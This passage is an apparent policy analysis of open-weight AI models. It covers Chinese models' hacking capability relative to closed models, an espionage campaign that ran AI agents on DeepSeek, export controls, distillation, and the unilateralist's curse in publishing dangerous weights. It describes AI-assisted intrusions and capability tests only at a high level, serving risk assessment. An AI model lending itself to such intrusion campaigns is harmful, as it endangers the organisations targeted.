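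Some recent tests show a much smaller gap. In November the Israeli firm A Security hid 14 flaws in each of several new web applications, which no model could have seen in training. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93% of them on average, more than any of the five closed models tested, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. But the test left out Astra, and the closed models included Google's cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports on a test by the company Vals, in which a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks in two simulated network attacks. OpenAI's Daybreak, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%.

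When most models solve most of a test, their scores are weak evidence of which models could do something harder. These results suggest that open models are close behind at attacking ordinary websites and networks. To reach Critical, a model would have to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. K3's failure to execute code in Chrome suggests that open models had furthest to go on this in July.

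### Biology is mostly untested

Much less is known about biological weapons. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI recorded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A model could therefore do badly on this test by giving detailed instructions that don't work and wouldn't help a terrorist.

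AISI's comparison of open and closed models and the joint test of K3 both cover only hacking. General science scores are a poor substitute. GLM-5.2 got 91.4% on a set of graduate-level questions, slightly above Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but a multiple-choice exam doesn't show whether a model can help someone fix a failed laboratory experiment.

An open model may therefore have passed Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, without anyone outside its developer knowing. This is quite possible because open models have surpassed many earlier closed models in general ability. The evidence is too thin to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones in reaching the threshold.

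### Misuse so far

Attackers already use Chinese models. The attacks in 14 countries that CrowdStrike reported in October came from a Chinese-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including foreign ministries and American defence companies. CrowdStrike confirmed break-ins at nine of them. The group used ARTEX, a program that splits an attack into tasks and assigns them to several AI agents. It ran ARTEX mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A human gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

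The planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during one of these break-ins. CAISI's May report lists V4 Pro at $1.74 per million new input tokens and $0.0145 per million cached ones, so at those prices the bill would have been:

- If every token was new: 1,400 × $1.74 = $2,436.
- If every token was cached: 1,400 × $0.0145 = about $20.

DeepSeek had raised its prices by October, and nobody has said which of its models the group used, so the cost may have been higher. But even several times the larger sum is little money for a spy agency.

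The group may not have needed open weights. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX can also connect to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. None of the reports establishes whether the hackers ran downloaded weights or paid for DeepSeek's API. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, which summarizes CrowdStrike's findings, refers to "commercially available LLMs", which would cover both. If the group used the API, DeepSeek could in principle have spotted the attacks and closed the account. According to Deepwatch, attackers in an earlier campaign against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan combined V4 Pro with Anthropic's closed programming tool Claude Code, so closed products don't keep such groups out entirely.

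These attacks also didn't require a model above a threshold. The techniques were familiar. In one case, the agents got into a Greek government body's mail using keys from a 2022 export of its mail server's directory, and the body had probably not changed those keys since. AI mainly let a few people attack many targets at once.

Open weights would matter more if providers of closed models got better at catching attackers, because attackers can keep using copies of open weights even after the developer withdraws them. Similarly, ARTEX's developer withdrew its code in October because people were misusing it, but copies still circulate, and someone now offers a commercial edition.

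### When an open model might reach "Critical"

OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. Adding the estimated lags to that date gives a simple projection for when an open model would be as capable:

- **Four months:** 1 January 2027
- **Seven months:** 1 April 2027
- **Nine months:** 1 June 2027

One earlier case roughly fits AISI's range, although a single case doesn't prove much. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai published the weights of a model with similar skill at building attacks four to five months later, at the end of August.

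Astra may be harder to match. AISI warns that its figure doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 has since matched Mythos Preview on one kind of task, but K3, released a month earlier than GLM-5.3, was far behind. An average over many easy and medium tasks is also a poor guide to performance on the hardest ones, which a model must be able to do to be Critical.

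New abilities also reach the public only when a suitable model is released, so an ability that open models could have by February, for example, may not arrive until a release in June. Developers may choose to limit a model's dangerous abilities, as Moonshot did when it gave Kimi K3.1 Pro less hacking skill. An open model could therefore surpass Astra in mathematics and office work while remaining far behind it in cyberattacks.

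Other errors would make the projected date too late. AISI didn't try hard to get the best performance out of open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Further training or better tools could also push a downloaded model past the threshold months after its release. A crossing may also go unannounced, because no one is required to test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's models against OpenAI's definition.

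### The American rule on overseas data centres

Chinese developers may slow down because they are losing access to chips. Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required overseas data centres to have a licence to rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Data centres that already had such customers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, VOA reports. Before the rule, Chinese companies could legally use chips abroad that they couldn't import. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

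The limit is low for a flagship model but leaves room for older ones. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. If each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (an assumed but typical rate), the sum is:

- 750 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.
- 5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) = about 19 million seconds, or 224 days.

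A company that stayed just under the limit could train another K2.5 in a little over seven months, but a model that needed several times as much computation would take it years.

Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. In that case, Kimi K4 might come out around the middle of 2027. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and one source said the new rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. These sources are anonymous, and Chinese companies have some reason to exaggerate the harm from American controls or to blame them for delays that have other causes.

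A slowdown that begins now would delay the projected dates by less than the headlines suggest, because open models have already done some of the catching up. Suppose they were 5.5 months behind Astra (the middle of AISI's range) on 1 September, and that their progress slows to half its speed on 1 December.

- **At the old speed:** they match Astra in mid-February 2027.
- **With the slowdown:** by 1 December they have covered three of the 5.5 months. The other 2.5 take five months at half speed, so they match Astra around 1 May.

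In this example, the slowdown delays open models by 2.5 months. The delay would be longer for abilities beyond Astra's, since open models would make all the progress toward them at the slower rate.

Open models can also fall further behind the newest closed model and still reach Astra's level on the original schedule, if the frontier speeds up while they keep their old pace. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. That gap is partly due to rapid improvement in American models and to changes Artificial Analysis made to its tests.

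### Defences against distillation

Closed laboratories have also made it harder to train on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. According to the Reuters report, better defences have slowed Z.ai and Moonshot. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

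Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation and computing power affect different stages of model development. Distillation mostly helps with post-training, which teaches a finished base model to do particular tasks, so blocking it delays updates in the near term. A shortage of computing power does more harm to pretraining, the long first stage that produces a new base model.

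Distillation may be a poor way to teach a model hacking, because the public versions of closed models refuse much of this work and so provide few answers to copy. This could help explain why K3 did so well on general tests and so badly on browser attacks, as The Decoder also suggests. If that's right, blocking distillation will hold open models back more in ordinary work than in the skills OpenAI worries about.

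Developers can also switch to distilling from other companies' models. One of Reuters' sources said Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. Meta can't block anyone who runs the published weights of Muse Spark Open on their own machines.

### Huawei chips and better methods

Chinese companies hope to replace the missing Nvidia chips with Huawei's, but on paper Huawei's are far weaker. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT will perform 2 quadrillion operations a second at its lowest precision, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. If DeepSeek filled its planned data centre with 160,000 of these Huawei chips, it would have the raw speed of about 9,000 Rubins (160,000 × 2 ÷ 35). That is still more than twice the number of chips Mistral used for Large 4 (3,800), and Mistral's chips were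 older.

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for months, so the chips' rated speed is only part of the problem. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether Huawei's systems can do this reliably. He expects the American rule to affect companies unequally, because Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, but thinks the change could later make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

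Better training methods are a stronger reason to doubt a long delay, especially for hacking. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". In two months, Z.ai went from GLM-5.2, which AISI and CAISI compared with February's Opus 4.6, to a model that nearly matched Mythos Preview at building browser attacks. Chip controls do least to stop gains like these, which don't require a new pretraining run.

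In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claims that a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Outsiders haven't confirmed this, and Z.ai has an incentive to praise GLM-5.4 because its larger model, GLM-5.5, is late. But if the claim is even partly true, the delay to GLM-5.5 won't necessarily delay an open-weight model with Astra's hacking skills by the same amount.

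## Whether one remaining publisher is enough

Even if most developers keep their dangerous models private, a single developer that publishes one can supply everyone. An attacker doesn't care whether the weights came from Moonshot, Mistral or an unknown start-up. The outcome may therefore depend much more on the least cautious developer able to build such a model than on how cautious the others are.

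### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group in which any member can, without the others' agreement, take a step that affects everyone. Each member wants what is best for all and acts only if they expect the step to do more good than harm, but their estimates contain random errors. If the step is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who wrongly thinks it's a good idea.

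One example is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. They may have been right, but once they published, the four governments could no longer keep the mechanism secret by staying silent.

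If each of *N* developers independently has the same chance *p* of publishing, the formula is:

**Chance of at least one release = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N***

This example assumes that each of eight developers (five Chinese, two American and one French) has a 20% chance, an invented figure, of publishing a model past a dangerous-capability threshold.

- Eight separate decisions: 1 − 0.8⁸ = about 83%.
- Beijing decides for all five Chinese companies, which leaves four decisions: 1 − 0.8⁴ = about 59%.

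To bring the first figure down to 10%, each of the eight would have to cut its own chance of publishing to about 1.3%.

Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop its companies, by law or by other means. But a single decision-maker helps only if it is reasonably strict. If Beijing were 60% likely to allow a release, the total chance of a release would be about 80%, almost as high as with eight separate decisions. Even if Beijing always refused, the total would be 49% because of the other three developers. Bostrom and colleagues note that deferring to national laws can recreate the unilateralist's curse between countries, since the country with the most favorable view of the step is the most likely to allow it.

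### Independence and equal capability

Real developers don't decide independently, because they read the same research, run similar tests and hear about the same accidents. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a frightening incident before they decide, and each developer has a 5% chance of publishing if it happens and a 35% chance if it doesn't. Each developer's overall chance of publishing is still 20%, but the chance of at least one release falls from 83% to about 65%.

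Competition can make the last publisher more likely to continue, because it can attract users who want open weights as other companies stop releasing them. Its chance of publishing might rise from 20% to 50%, for example. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good. But a developer that earns money from a release and bears little of the harm might publish even if it judged the danger correctly.

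The eight developers also won't reach a threshold at the same time. If only two can build the model at first, the chance of a release is 36%. If both hold back, release is delayed until a third developer catches up. That could take longer than its usual lag if it had been building on the leaders' published weights.

This benefit can shrink over time. If a single publisher has an independent 20% chance of publishing each of four successive flagship models, it has a 59% chance of publishing at least one.

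### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

The strength of this argument depends on which models are already public. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, releasing another adds little risk. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a fairly good example. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so withholding gpt-oss would not have kept that level of ability from attackers.

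An existing model can substitute for a new one only if it matches it in the relevant skill and is about as easy to run. A model that finds software flaws can't replace one that also breaks into systems unaided. Small differences between models can also add up over a series of releases.

The argument is weaker if the rival model isn't public yet. Suppose a release causes 10 units of harm a month and a competitor would publish an equal model in six months. Publishing now would cause 60 units of harm that waiting would avoid. Defenders against cyberattacks could also use those six months to repair their systems.

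The argument becomes circular when each developer relies on the others' expected releases. Suppose eight developers each have an independent 20% chance of releasing a model. Each then sees a 79% chance that at least one of the other seven will release. If that persuades all of them to raise their own chance to 50%, the chance of a release by someone else rises to 99%, and everyone's prediction looks correct. If they all trusted each other and cut their own chance to 2%, it would fall to 13%.

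Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a developer deciding whether to publish should consider the case where everyone else holds back. Its choice matters most then, because it hardly affects the harm if somebody else publishes an equivalent model at the same time. But if the seven other developers hold back, they may have looked at similar evidence and decided against publishing, which should make the eighth doubt its own judgement.

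In a simple case, the step's true value and each member's error follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should then act if their estimate is above 0. In a group of two, each member should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and in a group of four, only if it is above 1.

They also suggest a vote among those able to act. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference the next February settled on guidelines. Open-weight developers would find such an agreement harder to reach because they are spread across rival countries and have more money at stake. The result would also depend on who voted. A vote among companies that usually publish their models would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which could publish theirs but choose not to.

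The main objection is that dissenters are sometimes right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would probably have voted against it. Supporters of open weights could see themselves as similar dissenters, resisting a few powerful companies. Bostrom and colleagues accept that conformity does harm where people are already too reluctant to act alone. Developers of open models don't seem too reluctant, since they keep the gains from a release while other people bear most of the harm.

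### What continued release does for the balance of power

If one publisher continued, people outside the closed laboratories would still have a strong model that nobody could take away. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that open weights spread the ability to build, test and govern AI beyond a few countries and companies. They work for Concordia AI and Z.ai, and Z.ai publishes open-weight models. But researchers who worry about misuse also take this argument seriously. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), for example, warns that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power.

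Governments have a particular reason to want the weights, since the owner of a closed model can cut off their service. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an argument by Chinese legal scholars that this risk remains even when the closed model is domestic and keeps data in the country. The same risk exists in Brazil or Kenya, where the owner would probably be foreign.

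The last publisher would matter more to these users than any single publisher does now, because they would have no other source of new open models. That dependence would give the company, and perhaps its government, quite a lot of influence, even if it released models to spread power.

Having the weights also isn't the same as being able to use them. Tse and colleagues divide users into four groups:

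- **Ordinary users** run existing tools and copy tricks that others have published.
- **Skilled developers** can fine-tune a model on one machine.
- **Professional teams** can retrain it fully and build agents around it.
- **Well-resourced actors** have data, staff and computing power comparable to a developer's.

Only the last two groups are likely to run a model as large as Kimi K3 on their own hardware. Everyone else has to rent machines or buy access from a host, and even Moonshot couldn't serve everyone who wanted K3. Much of the power in a world dominated by open-weight models would belong to whoever owned the data centres, though Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, has warned that such a world could become "full AI communism", as Scientific American reports.

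These limits apply to attackers too. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing its largest models changes little for China's security, because most people can't run them at a dangerous scale and the United States, which can, already has better ones. Webster adds that Mythos found serious software flaws when skilled researchers ran it with Anthropic's computing power. A criminal who downloaded an equally capable model would still need some of that skill and hardware.

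This is reassuring about the first few weeks after a release, but less so once altered copies are circulating and smaller models have caught up.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) asks which groups would lack an equally useful model if a developer withheld its own. Spy agencies and organised criminals can steal weights, distill a closed model or buy access through intermediaries, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software often can't. Withholding might therefore delay defenders more than the most capable attackers.

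In his model, a group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Release eliminates the time a group would spend without one. His illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, 0.70 for defenders, and close to zero for opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get.

| Group | Has a substitute after a year without release | Added by release |
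|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0% | Almost 100 points |

With these numbers, release helps opportunistic attackers most, defenders second, and spies least. Whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends on how much damage each group can do or prevent.

The numbers also depend on how many other publishers remain. Commey includes competitors' releases among the ways to find a substitute, and that route disappears if everyone else has stopped publishing. Suppose the rate at which attackers find substitutes then falls from 0.95 to 0.30. After a year, 74% of attackers would still lack an equal model, instead of 39%, so the last publisher's restraint would delay far more of them than the same restraint does today.

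Commey compares four policies: permanent control, early access for defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with minimal safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6%, early access for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and immediate publication with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. These figures aren't probabilities. Permanent control's share rose to 32.3% when he allowed a wider range of assumptions.

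His assumptions about safeguards may also be too favourable to release. In the baseline, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though a skilled person can remove them. That figure is plausible on the day of release, but it should fall once a copy without them is easy to find.

The counterargument that defenders gain the same tools is strongest for cyberattacks, where Hugging Face has already had to defend itself with an open-weight model. It is much weaker for pathogens, because defences against them take longer to build. Commey's model takes the expected cost of irreversible disasters as an input, so it can't be used to decide whether to publish an AI model that might help cause one.

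### A threshold shared by Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China would reduce each country's gain from publishing, because neither would lose users to the other's dangerous model. It would also remove the best reason to think that someone else would publish such a model anyway. If both governments enforced the agreement on their seven companies in the example, only the French developer could still publish, and the chance of a release would fall from 83% to 20%.

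Some Chinese scholars have already proposed suitable rules. Cheung and Wang describe Huang Li's proposal for a list of models that developers may not publish. The list would cover weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Read literally, the second category might ban almost every good coding model, so the two governments would need a narrower test. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, who thinks China may come to share the American view that such models are too dangerous to release.

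The US-China talks so far fall well short of this. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the dialogue agreed in September has no means of enforcement or verification. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would be a useful first step. Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

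When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Xi asked for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent later said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement would not cover published weights.

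American fears about losing the lead are another obstacle. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and none had a clear answer. An agreement limited to dangerous open weights would hold American companies back less than a general slowdown, since most of their best models are closed. China would give up more and might ask for something in return, such as chips.

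### Liability and hosting rules

Liability would increase the publisher's share of the harm, the *s* in the inequality G > *s* × H. But it might have the least effect where it is most needed, when somebody modifies an open model to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review, says it is unclear who should be accountable in such cases. The marks that might identify an altered copy are also hard to preserve.

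Companies with money in countries with strong courts would respond to liability first. Suppose liability cut the chance of publishing from 20% to 5% for each of seven developers, but an eighth had few assets, operated beyond the reach of those courts, and became 50% likely to publish as competitors left. The chance of at least one release would still be about 65%.

Hosting rules would reduce what the publisher gains. A government could forbid cloud companies from selling access to a model past a threshold, or require platforms such as Hugging Face to refuse to host its weights. This would hurt a company like Moonshot, which wants a share of hosts' revenue, but would have little effect on one that publishes for prestige.

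The United States would have to create such a rule first. Cheung and Wang found that the country has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

Even with a hosting rule, somebody could move the file to a foreign site or share it privately. Such rules would therefore do little about a model that fits on one graphics card. They would be more useful against very large models, because most attackers have to rent machines to run them, and a cloud company can ask what the machines are for. Hosting rules could also cut off honest users sooner than criminals, who have more practice at getting around such rules.

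### Giving defenders a head start

Early access for defenders is easier for a publisher to accept, because it can still release the weights and keep most of the benefit. Early access reduces the harm, H, by giving people time to fix their software. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai first let selected security partners examine GLM-5.3, then offered wider access, and then published the weights.

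A short head start may achieve very little. In Commey's model, it works if a defender finishes putting protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. His baseline gives defenders an average of about five months to do this. With the attackers' rate of 0.95 a year, the chance of success is:

| Length of head start | Chance that a typical defender is ready in time |
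|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% |
| Six months | 60% |
| One year | 70% |

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 about two weeks after announcing the model, although its partners may have started work earlier. A longer wait helps only if attackers have no faster route. In one of Commey's other examples, defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months by such a route, so defenders finish first only one time in nine, even with an unlimited head start.

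A commercial publisher probably won't wait six months by choice, since its model would be old by then. It would also have to trust every partner not to leak the weights. Governments could replace some of the lost income by paying for the delay or buying access for defenders. They could also pay a developer not to publish at all. In the earlier example, a company stood to gain $40 million by imposing $990 million of expected harm on others, so a payment of $50 million would be cheap compared with the harm. But once one government had paid, other developers would have a reason to build dangerous models and ask for the same.

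Funding safer alternatives avoids that problem. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority rather than leave the field to China. A good model without advanced hacking or weapons skills could draw ordinary customers away from the last publisher and reduce what that publisher earns from a dangerous release. It wouldn't attract people who wanted those skills, so it would help only if losing the other customers persuaded the publisher to stop releasing dangerous models.
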